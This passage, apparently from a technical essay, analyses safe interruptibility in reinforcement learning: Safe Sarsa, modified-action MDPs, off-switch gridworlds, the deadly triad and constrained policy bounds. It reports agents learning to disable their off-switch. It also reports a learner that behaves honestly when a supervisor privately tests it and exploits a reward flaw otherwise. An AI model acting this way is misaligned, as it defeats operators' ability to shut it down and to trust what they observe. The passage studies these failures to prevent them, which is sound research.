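The second step requires the robot to update the entry for the action it took, even if it chose a different one. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses to fetch a box, an operator makes it go in, and the program records the step as "fetch". If this happens on half of its steps outside, the robot learns that fetching often leads indoors for no reward. Its estimates settle at about 5.2 for going out and 6 for sorting, so it stays in. The program still uses Q-learning's update formula, but a mistake in one line of code makes the robot treat the operators' interruptions as part of how the warehouse works.

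Deleting every episode that contains an interruption does not always avoid such problems either. The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a small example in which one action is worth γ/2 and another γ/3, but the worse action looks better after the deletions. This could happen if an action yields reward only when it leads to a certain state and operators always interrupt the robot there, because deleting the interrupted episodes would then delete all the action's successes.

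### How Sarsa loses the property and regains it

Unlike Q-learning's update, Sarsa's counts the forced actions. In the two-state task, when the agent obeys almost every interruption, the action after arriving in state 2 is nearly always *b*. That action earns nothing, and the rewards after it are worth at most 0.5 × 2 = 1. So Sarsa's estimate for *a* in state 1 can't settle above 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Its estimate for *b* in that state settles at 1.8, so it learns to stay in state 1.

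Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change and call the result Safe Sarsa. When Safe Sarsa updates an entry, it uses a next action drawn from its usual policy, whether or not the robot takes that action. If an operator forces *b*, the update still uses the action the agent would probably have taken, which is *a*. The table shows where the estimates for state 1 settle once the agent obeys nearly every interruption.

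| Learner | Value of state 2 used in the update | Estimate for *a* | Estimate for *b* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | *a* |
| Sarsa | at most 1 | at most 1.5 | 1.8 | *b* |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | *a* |

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning. They also extended the result to an uncomputable agent that learns in any deterministic computable environment. They were unsure whether it holds for methods that search for a good policy without estimating the values of actions.

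### Varying the override and the algorithm

Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied these policy-search methods, among others, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They varied both the kind of interruption and the kind of learner to find what determines the outcome. Their paper is a good example of robustness analysis, although they don't use the term.

To do so, they defined a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with one extra function, P_A(a | π, s). This function gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, it equals the probability that the policy gives to a. Otherwise it can be almost anything. It can represent an operator with a button, a safety filter that blocks certain actions, a worn motor, or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to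 fit on a small chip. It can even represent a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

Langlois and Everitt sort the objectives of reinforcement learning algorithms into three groups. In an ordinary Markov decision process, all three lead to the same optimal policies, so the choice between them rarely matters. When something modifies the agent's actions, they can lead to different policies.

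Reward maximization means finding the policy that collects the most reward in practice, with all overrides in effect. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies and keeping what scores well, regardless of how the score was obtained. A policy that avoids the overrides will often score better because, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) also notes, ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal.

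Bellman optimality is the objective of Q-learning. It means finding values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′. The function P_A does not appear anywhere in this equation, so the solution is the same whatever the overrides are. The proof takes two lines, yet it extends Orseau and Armstrong's finding about Q-learning from a button to every kind of override in the model, as long as the agent keeps visiting every pair of state and action.

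Sarsa's objective replaces the maximum with the value of the next action under the agent's policy. This is ambiguous because the next action can be the one the policy would choose, which gives Safe Sarsa, or the one actually taken, which gives ordinary Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt call these versions Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa, respectively.

| Algorithm | On-policy or off-policy | Response to overrides |
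|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa (Safe Sarsa) | On-policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Avoids later ones, ignores those on the current step |
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | Avoids both |

Empirical Sarsa picks its current action as though nobody will change it, but expects people to change its later ones. In some tasks it never settles on a policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action gives a reward of 2, the second gives −2, and the third gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. An override replaces the third action with the second, but only if the agent is certain to pick the third. While the agent is picking the first action, the third looks better, at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Once the agent always picks the third, the override starts, the third is worth 1 − 0.9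 × 2 = −0.8, and the first looks better. Mixing the first and third actions doesn't help, because the third then looks better and the agent shifts towards it.

The on-policy column in the table doesn't predict how the learners respond to overrides. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) attributed the contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa to the first being off-policy and the second on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but ignores overrides. The response depends on the objective, which for learners of this type means whether the update uses the next action actually taken. Räz corrected the diagnosis of the Volterra principle in much the same way. The practical lesson for engineers is to read the update rule, since the label "off-policy" is only a rough guide to it.

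Langlois and Everitt point out that in this more general setting, occasional random actions (the epsilon-greedy method) no longer guarantee that a robot visits every pair of state and action, because an override can cancel the random actions too. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting the robot occasionally ignore its button, but a reliable safety filter allows no such exceptions.

If operators in the warehouse send the robot back in every time it goes out, it never fetches a box, so its estimate for fetching stays at the programmer's initial value. If that value is 0, the robot estimates that going back in is the best action once outside. It then values going out at 4.86 and sorting at 6, so it learns to stay in. If the initial value is 10, it keeps going out. A Q-learner can therefore still learn to avoid its operators if they interrupt it every time and its initial estimates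 are low.

### The off-switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions in two of the small grid worlds that Leike and colleagues had built to test deep-learning agents. In the Off-Switch world, a robot walks through a narrow corridor to a goal that gives a reward of 50, and it loses 1 for every step. In one cell of the corridor, there is a 50 percent chance that a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, so a stopped robot ends up with about −100. The robot can prevent this by first detouring to a button that disables the off-switch. The detour increases the robot's expected reward, but the designers want it to leave the button alone.

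In the Whisky-and-Gold world, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the gold, which ends the episode, and a reward of 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. If it drinks the whisky, 90% of its later actions are random, so it takes a long time to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to walk around the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt made the whisky world smaller and biased the drunken steps away from the goal, so that drinking would still put the agent at a disadvantage. They then trained four algorithms, including an evolution strategy, for at least ten million steps each.

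| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the four does what the designers want in both worlds. Q-learning treats the drunken steps just as it treats the supervisor's interference. It values the cells beyond the whisky as if it could walk straight to the gold from there, so it counts the whisky as 5 extra points with no drawback. The algorithm doesn't distinguish a legitimate operator's interference from damage to the agent, and its value estimates ignore both. This makes the agent safe to interrupt but doesn't stop it from damaging itself.

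An engineer can get the right behaviour in both worlds if she decides in advance which disturbances the robot should learn from. She records the action the robot actually took when the supervisor intervenes, but the action it meant to take when whisky makes it stagger, so that Q-learning treats the staggering as part of the world and learns to avoid it. Recording the intended action ruined the warehouse robot, but it helps here. She still has to foresee each kind of disturbance and be able to tell them apart when they occur, which seems feasible for a button and a flask but much less so for a robot working among people. The method also can't be used for overrides that depend on more of the policy than the action it would choose in the current state.

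Insensitivity can be a fault in other settings too. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) apply the modified-action model to language models that solve puzzles with a partner. They argue that standard training on human preferences makes a model tend to ignore its partner's suggestions, including good ones. Their proof treats the trained model as an exact solution of a Bellman equation, so it also concerns an idealized agent.

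### Several learners at once

Orseau and Armstrong's robot learns alone, but El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied several learners that share a world. Their first example is two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's car in front of Bob's. Each car earns reward for speed and loses some for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, even though nobody ever interrupts it. Adam can still brake, but he has become afraid to. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this could happen even if each car used an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own.

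They needed a new definition because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and the cars' policies may never converge. The definition has two conditions. First, the learners must still try everything infinitely often under some schedule that raises θ to 1. Second, given the current tables, the state and the action, the probabilities for the next update must not depend on θ. This requires interruptions to leave each step of learning unbiased, but it doesn't guarantee where the learning ends up, so interruptions may still push the group towards one stable pattern of behaviour instead of another.

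Joint action Q-learners meet this definition because they store a value for every combination of all the agents' actions. An interruption changes which combination occurs, but not what that combination leads to. However, ten robots with two actions each have 1,024 combinations in every state, so engineers often use independent Q-learners, which store values only for their own actions and don't meet the definition.

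El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but chooses at random 20 percent of the time to explore. Without interruptions it plays 0 on 10 percent of its turns, so the first agent earns a point 10 percent of the time when it plays 0. If the second agent obeys interruptions 90 percent of the time, this falls to 1 percent. The first agent can't observe the cause of this drop, and lowers its estimate of the value of playing 0.

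To restore the property, every learner receives a signal whenever an operator interrupts any of them, and they all skip the update for that step. Unlike the naive deletion that went wrong earlier, this doesn't remove successes more often than failures, because the interruption depends only on the state and the actions, not on how the step turns out.

Even with the signal, the guarantee is slow to take effect, and adding learners makes it much slower. The proof relies on steps in which all the agents explore at once and none is interrupted. If each agent explores with probability 0.1 and ignores interruptions with probability 0.1, the chance of such a step for ten agents under constant interruption is one in 10²⁰. El Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this is the worst case, and that operators in practice would not try to interrupt every agent on every step.

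### The four questions for a tabular learner

*Which assumptions does the practical system break?* A programmer with a small task can meet several of the proof's assumptions exactly. She can keep the states finite and the rewards bounded, and have the program record the action the robot really took. She can't let the robot learn forever, and she can seldom rule out that it will break something beyond repair. The robot must also see the whole state, which real sensors seldom allow. Many robots make up for poor sensors with a memory of recent observations, but an override can disrupt that memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated drones with such a memory collided more often after a temporary override had ended. The drones had already finished learning, so the override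 could not have taught them to avoid interruption. It had left their memory in a state poorly suited to flying when they regained control.

The result still holds with nearly any other override in place of the button, and with Safe Sarsa in place of Q-learning. It fails for independent learners without a signal, and it can fail when an override is so reliable that the robot never learns what the blocked action does. All of these variations keep the table, so they are not evidence about whether the result holds without one.

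In a finite task, the robot can act as the ideal agent would even if its value estimates are slightly wrong. If the best action in a state is worth 0.1 more than the next best, as in the two-state task, the robot chooses correctly once all its estimates are within 0.05 of the truth. This margin disappears when the robot loses no reward by disabling the switch. If the button in the Off-Switch world lay on the shortest path to the goal, a perfect Q-learner would press it on the way and still meet the definition of safely interruptible.

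The grid-world results provide some independent evidence, because they could have gone the other way. Virtual Sarsa is the most informative case. If being on-policy were what mattered, it should have disabled the switch and avoided the whisky, but it did the opposite. The Off-Switch runs also show how easily practice departs from the proof. The theorem requires a shrinking learning rate, but this made the robots extremely slow to learn how much reward they lose from a permanent interruption, so Langlois and Everitt used a fixed rate of 0.1. Late in training, Virtual Sarsa's average probability of disabling the switch rose again, and individual runs alternated between leaving the button alone and pressing it. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate is the likely cause.

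## Interrupting a Q-learner that uses a neural network

Langlois and Everitt showed that the correct values satisfy an equation that does not include interruptions, so any learner that finds those values will act as if nobody interrupts it, whether or not it stores them in a table. Orseau and Armstrong needed the table to prove that the learner finds the correct values. An engineer who replaces the table with a neural network therefore has to ask whether the learner still finds them and, if it settles on other values, whether interruptions affect which ones.

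### What deep Q-learning changes

The network takes a description of the state as input and gives one estimate for each action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the algorithm calculates a target much as tabular Q-learning does, by adding the reward to the discounted best estimate for the next state. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimate for the action taken closer to this target.

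The convergence proof for the table depends on a property called contraction. Suppose no entry in the warehouse robot's table is wrong by more than 10. The reward in each target is correct, and the discount factor of 0.9 shrinks any error in the estimate of future reward, so on average no target is wrong by more than 9. As the entries move towards their targets, the largest error falls towards 9, then 8.1, and eventually zero. This works because each update changes only one entry. In a network, states share weights, so an update that improves one estimate can make another worse, and the largest error may grow.

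Deep Q-learning also stores recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Replay itself is compatible with the proof, because an action's consequences don't depend on when the robot took it. But the buffer has a limited size, so actions that the robot has stopped trying drop out of it, and the proof requires updates for every action in every state forever. Many versions also sample steps with large errors more often. If an action has random results, this gives surprising results too much weight and makes the average target wrong unless the engineer corrects for it.

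The original proof assumes that targets are computed from up-to-date estimates, but deep Q-learning computes them from a target network, a copy of the network that is refreshed only occasionally. This difference seems harmless when Q-values are stored in a table. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) cites earlier guarantees for tabular Q-learning with periodic copies.

Multi-step returns do more damage. With three steps, the target becomes

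r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ · max Q(s₃, a)

where s₃ is the state after three steps. The second and third rewards reflect any forced actions, so the overrides are now part of the equation that the estimates have to satisfy. Even a learner with a perfect table would then be sensitive to interruptions.

Finally, engineers stop training at some point. They usually reduce exploration on a fixed schedule and use learning rates that don't meet the proof's conditions. If a robot acts at random 1 percent of the time for its last 100,000 steps, it takes about 1,000 random actions, which have to cover every state it might need to know about.

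### The deadly triad

Deep Q-learning combines the three features that Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad", which can together make value estimates grow without limit. The three features are function approximation (such as a network in place of a table), bootstrapping (calculating targets from the learner's own estimates) and off-policy learning.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave a very small example in 1997. A robot moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there, and every reward is 0. The correct value of both states is therefore 0. The learner has a single weight *w*, and its estimates are *w* for state 1 and 2*w* for state 2, so it would be exactly right with *w* at 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, an update in state 1 gives

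w ← w + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

If *w* starts at 1, it reaches about 2.5 after ten such updates and about 11,500 after a hundred. The target is always nearly twice the estimate, so raising the estimate also raises the target.

Removing any one of the three features solves the problem. With a table, the estimate for state 1 would rise no higher than 1.98, because the entry for state 2 would not rise with it. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual total reward of 0, and each update would multiply *w* by 0.9. An on-policy learner would update state 2 far more often than state 1, since the robot spends nearly all its time there. Updating both states equally often would not be enough, because each update in state 2 multiplies *w* by 0.996, and it takes 24 of them to outweigh one update in state 1.

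An operator who keeps interrupting the robot by carrying it back to state 1 after a few steps reduces the share of updates in state 2, which could make the estimates diverge. If the robot stored its estimates in a table, the same interruptions would be harmless as long as the updates never stopped.

Using a target network, a copy of the network that is held fixed between refreshes, doesn't fix the example. Between refreshes, *w* approaches 1.98 times the copy's weight, so it can nearly double after every refresh. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) found that adding a second adjustable weight does fix it. The estimates first grow, then return to the correct value of 0. So an example with one weight may be a poor guide to networks with many thousands.

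### How often the estimates diverge in practice

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games. They used 336 combinations of settings and ran each three times per game, for about 57,000 runs in total. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 100. They called it soft divergence when an estimate went beyond that limit.

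No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence occurred in 61 percent of runs that used plain Q-learning without a target network. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, much as in the example with two weights. Target networks made soft divergence much rarer. The table shows how three other settings affected plain Q-learning.

| Setting | Runs with soft divergence |
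|---|---|
| One-step returns | 94% |
| Ten-step returns | 21% |
| Small network | 53% |
| Larger network | 67% |
| Uniform sampling from the buffer | 52% |
| Strong preference for steps with large errors | 77% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but found that larger networks diverged more, although they also played better.

Ten-step returns made learning more stable and improved the scores, but they also make the robot sensitive to interruptions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, mentions on-policy learning as another way to make training more stable. That can also make the robot sensitive to interruptions, as ordinary Sarsa does. An engineer who wants to avoid this sensitivity should use target networks for stability instead, or correct the multi-step returns for the actions that operators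 forced.

### Proofs for learners without a table

Theorists still don't fully understand how Q-learning behaves when its estimates aren't stored in a table. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), Q-learning can be unstable even with linear function approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. Researchers have proved convergence only under extra conditions or for modified algorithms.

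Lee studied the linear case with a target network and proved that learning converges if the engineer refreshes the copy rarely enough and the features meet a mathematical condition, which the two-state example fails. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Zhang and colleagues for deep Q-learning. Under their assumptions, the largest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the replay buffer, so a buffer four times as large halves the error. Since the estimates approach the correct values, the argument about overrides applies to this learner too, as long as it uses one-step targets and records the actions that the robot actually took.

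Zhang and colleagues assume that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the correct values exactly. An engineer can't easily check this assumption, and if it fails, a learner may converge and still be sensitive to interruptions. Suppose a warehouse has two loading bays that a small network can't tell apart. Fetching a box is worth 10 at the first bay and 4 at the second, and going back in is worth 6 at either. If the robot's recorded fetches come equally from both bays, the network's estimate for fetching settles at the average, 7, which is more than 6, so the robot fetches. Now suppose operators interrupt the robot so often at the first bay that only a tenth of its recorded fetches happen there. The estimate settles at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is less than 6, so the robot goes back in at both bays.

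In Lee's linear setting, too, when the features can't represent the correct values, the solution depends on how often the learner samples each state and action. Some modified algorithms have a related problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several that restore convergence, including one that penalizes large weights. But a penalty can shift the point to which the estimates converge, so proving that they converge doesn't necessarily prove that they converge to the correct values.

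Another option is to change the learner so that it fits the theory better. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) worked out roughly when a network's update is a contraction, and used the analysis to design a new algorithm. The algorithm learned stably on simulated robots without a target network, and performed about as well as the best methods of the time. This resembles the earlier suggestion to state what a heuristic must do for a theorem to hold and then test whether it does.

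### Rainbow and A2C at the off-switch

Leike and colleagues tested two deep learners in the Off-Switch world, where a robot can take a detour to a button that disables its off-switch. One was Rainbow, which combines deep Q-learning with several later improvements. The other was A2C, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly by making actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The researchers trained each learner for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable.

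A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as the theorem predicts. But this result depended on two choices Leike and colleagues made when setting up Rainbow.

They had to change their code so that Rainbow updated its estimate for the action the robot carried out instead of the one it proposed, the same precaution the warehouse robot needed. When the supervisor stops the robot in the corridor, the robot keeps proposing to go left, towards the goal, but the interruption makes it move up into a wall until the episode ends. If the program records the proposed action, then after one interrupted episode and one normal one it will have more than 90 steps in which going left led nowhere and only one in which it worked. Rainbow would learn that the corridor is nearly impassable unless it disables the switch first. If the program records "up" instead, Rainbow learns only that moving into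 the wall is useless.

Recording the proposed action is common in reinforcement learning. For example, many researchers test their algorithms with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the learner chose. They normally record the chosen action because they want the learner to allow for the repeats. An engineer who adds an off-switch to such a program has to record the action actually carried out during interruptions instead.

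The other choice was to use one-step returns, although Rainbow normally uses several steps. A rough estimate, which leaves out discounting, suggests that Rainbow would still ignore the button with three-step returns but might press it with ten-step returns. The robot loses 1 point for every step it spends stuck, and the supervisor stops it half the time. With three-step returns, the target for entering the interruption cell includes two stuck steps whenever the supervisor stops the robot, so the target is 1 point too low on average. With ten-step returns, it is 4.5 points too low, which is more than the roughly 4 points the robot loses by taking the detour to the button.

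In the Whisky-and-Gold world, three steps are enough to change the behaviour. Leike and colleagues report that the agent then quickly learns to avoid the whisky. This is probably because drunkenness lasts, so the estimates for all the later cells also include drunken steps and the effects add up.

Rainbow and A2C differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference was responsible. Leike and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment in the Whisky-and-Gold world, comparing Rainbow with a version that used Sarsa's update instead of Q-learning's. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and the Sarsa version avoided it. In this experiment, the update rule had the same effect with a network as with a table.

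Dropping a quarter of the runs would normally be worrying in a safety test, since the dropped runs could include the dangerous ones. This is less of a problem if Leike and colleagues ranked the runs by reward, because a robot that disables its switch earns more and would have stayed in the sample. A bigger limitation is that the worlds have at most 100 cells. A Q-learner could easily handle them with a table instead of a network, so the experiments test the network and its heuristics only on tasks that don't need them.

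### Theories that predict how well deep learners do

A theorem about tables could still be useful if it predicted what deep learners do, even if some of its assumptions are false for them. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested this for learning speed in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They computed complete tables for 155 tasks from popular benchmarks, some with tens of millions of states, and used them to calculate the maximum number of steps needed to learn each task under various theories. They then trained two deep learners, DQN (the standard form of deep Q-learning) and PPO (a popular policy-gradient method), on every task for five million steps.

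Worst-case theory was a very poor guide to how much training the learners would need. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions to choose from, the theory allows for up to about 10²⁵ steps of training, but both learners needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues noticed that in 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

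They turned this observation into a measure called the effective horizon. It is based on an algorithm that tries every sequence of *k* actions *m* times, finishing each attempt with random actions. The algorithm then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward and moves on to the next step. With A available actions, the effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the algorithm finds the best policy at least half the time. For an episode of T steps, the algorithm needs T² × A^H steps of training. In the Freeway example, H is at most 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps. That is still more than a hundred times too many, but far closer than 10²⁵.

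The table shows how closely the ranking of tasks by each quantity matches their ranking by the number of steps the deep learners needed. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Predictor | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Bound for systematic exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Time to try everything by acting at random | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 |
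| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| The other deep learner's result | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon predicted each learner's results about as well as the other learner's results did. However, calculating it exactly requires the complete table, which engineers don't have for most real tasks. The effective horizon also leaves out generalization, the main reason for using a network.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) dealt with part of this in a follow-up study, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They added sticky actions to the same tasks, so that a fixed sequence of actions no longer worked and the learner had to generalize. They designed an algorithm called SQIRL, which explores at random, uses a network to estimate the value of acting randomly, and then looks a few steps ahead. They proved how much data it needs, assuming the network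 predicts well on situations like those it was trained on. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 tasks, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved 85 percent of the tasks that both DQN and PPO solved, and none of the tasks that both failed.

This is good evidence that an idealized account can predict how well deep learners perform, but it may not predict how they respond to interruptions. SQIRL learns from the total rewards of random episodes, so its estimates would reflect anything operators forced the robot to do during them. Its results match those of deep Q-learning fairly closely, even though it lacks the feature that keeps interruptions from affecting what Q-learning learns.

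Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers should be more precise about how their benchmarks correspond to the underlying mathematics. For example, it hardly matters in most benchmarks whether "action" means the action the robot proposed or the one it carried out, but in the off-switch problem this can determine whether the robot disables the switch.

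### Policy-gradient methods

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. The question matters more now that companies widely use policy-gradient methods, which work this way, to train language models.

Nothing in the basic form of these methods makes them ignore interruptions. Pressing the button in the Off-Switch world leads to more reward on average, so the update makes pressing more likely, and A2C did learn to press the button. This agrees with Langlois and Everitt's result for learners that maximize the reward they actually receive.

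Langlois and Everitt used another small world to show that policy search can lead to a worse outcome than a disabled switch. The robot chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, but 10 percent of the time it gets the other one. It can do the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, for 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the robot acts in reality, a supervisor privately runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the robot loses 3 points.

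| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest robot would earn 1.8. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

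The experiments did not include a policy-gradient method, which might behave differently. The usual update gives an action credit only for rewards that follow it in the same episode. The supervisor's private run is not part of the episode, so the robot would get no credit for behaving honestly in that run. A learner with separate parameters for each state would probably exploit the flaw in simulation and then avoid reality, as Empirical Sarsa did. With a network, what the robot learns in one state affects its behaviour in the other, so the result is harder to predict.

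A designer could try to make a policy-gradient method safely interruptible, though this would need its own proof. Many of these methods also train a second network to estimate values, and the designer could train that network with an update that ignores forced actions, as Safe Sarsa does. The policy would have to learn only from those estimates, because any actual rewards in its update would let the interruptions influence it again.

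For language models, the theorem may not address the right problem. It concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted during training. If nobody interrupts a model during training, it can't learn to avoid interruptions in this way, whatever algorithm its developers use. It might still resist them for reasons the theorem doesn't cover, such as something it picked up from its training text or a general habit of removing obstacles.

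### The four questions for a deep learner

Deep Q-learning necessarily breaks some of the proof's assumptions, but an engineer can avoid breaking others. She has to accept shared weights and finite training, but she can use one-step returns and make sure that her program records the executed action. Both are easy to check in the code, and each can change what the robot learns about its off-switch. Checking whether the network can represent the correct values is much harder.

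There is some evidence that the result still holds after these changes. Swapping the update rule inside Rainbow changed its behaviour in the expected direction, and proofs such as Zhang and colleagues' cover some networks under strong assumptions. Nobody has shown that the property holds for every combination of heuristics, and the bay example suggests that it can fail even when each update is correct.

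The detour to the button in the Off-Switch world lowers the robot's score by about 4 points, so errors of a little over 2 points in opposite directions in its value estimates are enough to make it press the button. Scores may not reveal such errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues found runs with estimates around 1,000, ten times the largest possible value, in which the learner still played reasonably well because it ranked most actions correctly.

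The independent evidence about off-switches comes mostly from Rainbow's runs in one small world. The result was favourable and could have been unfavourable, but it is weak evidence about larger tasks. A stronger test would add off-switches to tasks like Laidlaw and colleagues', where researchers can calculate exactly what the robot loses by disabling the switch. They could then vary this loss and count how often deep Q-learners press the button in all runs.

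## Learning under safety constraints

An engineer who can't predict what a neural network will learn may still be able to limit what it does. Researchers have proved guarantees for learning algorithms that keep a measure of an agent's unsafe behaviour near a limit, and for filters that block any action that could break a rule. The guarantee for filters holds much better when the agent learns with a neural network instead of a table, though it relies on a different idealization.

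### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a cost as well as a reward. The warehouse robot might incur a cost of 1 whenever it drives fast near people. The designer sets a limit *d*, and a policy π is acceptable if its expected discounted total cost, J_C(π), is at most *d*. The agent should find the acceptable policy with the highest reward.

Subtracting the cost from the reward would be simpler, but the designer would have to guess how heavily to weight the cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred enormous costs when the weight was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5.

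A limit on expected cost constrains only the average across episodes. A robot that incurs zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), simulated cars trained under such a limit exceeded it in 20.8 percent of test episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2 percent.

### A small step at a time

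If engineers know all the rules of a small task, they can calculate the best acceptable policy directly. Achiam and colleagues wanted a method for neural networks that would also stay near the limit during training. Their method, CPO, has to judge a new policy before running it, so it estimates the new policy's cost from data that the present policy π_k collected:

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

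The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action *a* in state *s* instead of following π_k there. E averages over the states the old policy visited and the actions the new policy would choose in them.

This mismatch can make the formula underestimate the cost. Suppose the robot spends a tenth of its time in a busy aisle and drives fast for a tenth of its time there. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected cost is 1. An update then doubles both fractions. The formula adds the effects of the two changes and predicts a cost of about 3. The true cost is about 4, because the robot now drives fast twice as often in a place where it spends twice as much time.

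CPO keeps such errors small by taking small steps. It searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. From the policies in this region whose estimated cost is within the limit, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The update in the aisle example has a divergence of about 0.05, so a δ of 0.01 would rule it out.

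### What the bound permits

Achiam and colleagues proved that the policy after such a step satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The square root comes from an inequality that uses KL divergence to bound the change in action probabilities. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from summing costs over time, and the other from the fact that a change in behaviour also changes which states the robot visits later.

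The table shows how much excess over the limit the bound permits when δ is 0.01, ε is 0.1 and each step costs at most 1.

| Discount factor | Largest possible cost | Permitted excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound permits a policy that incurs the maximum cost on every step, so it rules out no policy. With ε unchanged, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to reduce the permitted excess to 1.

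In the aisle example the formula allows an error of about 340, while the actual error was about 1. A learner can therefore be safe even when the bound is this loose, but the theorem doesn't support a strong claim that it is. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) nevertheless credits CPO with "ensuring each policy update is safe".

Achiam and colleagues describe an update that provably keeps the policy within the cost limit, provided the first policy is within it. The update increases the estimated cost by a penalty for departing from the old policy. When the discount factor is close to 1, this penalty is so large that the policy might hardly change, so they used the trust region instead.

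### From the bound to the code

The bound also assumes that the learner solves the update exactly. For a network with thousands of weights this is impractical, so CPO makes several approximations:

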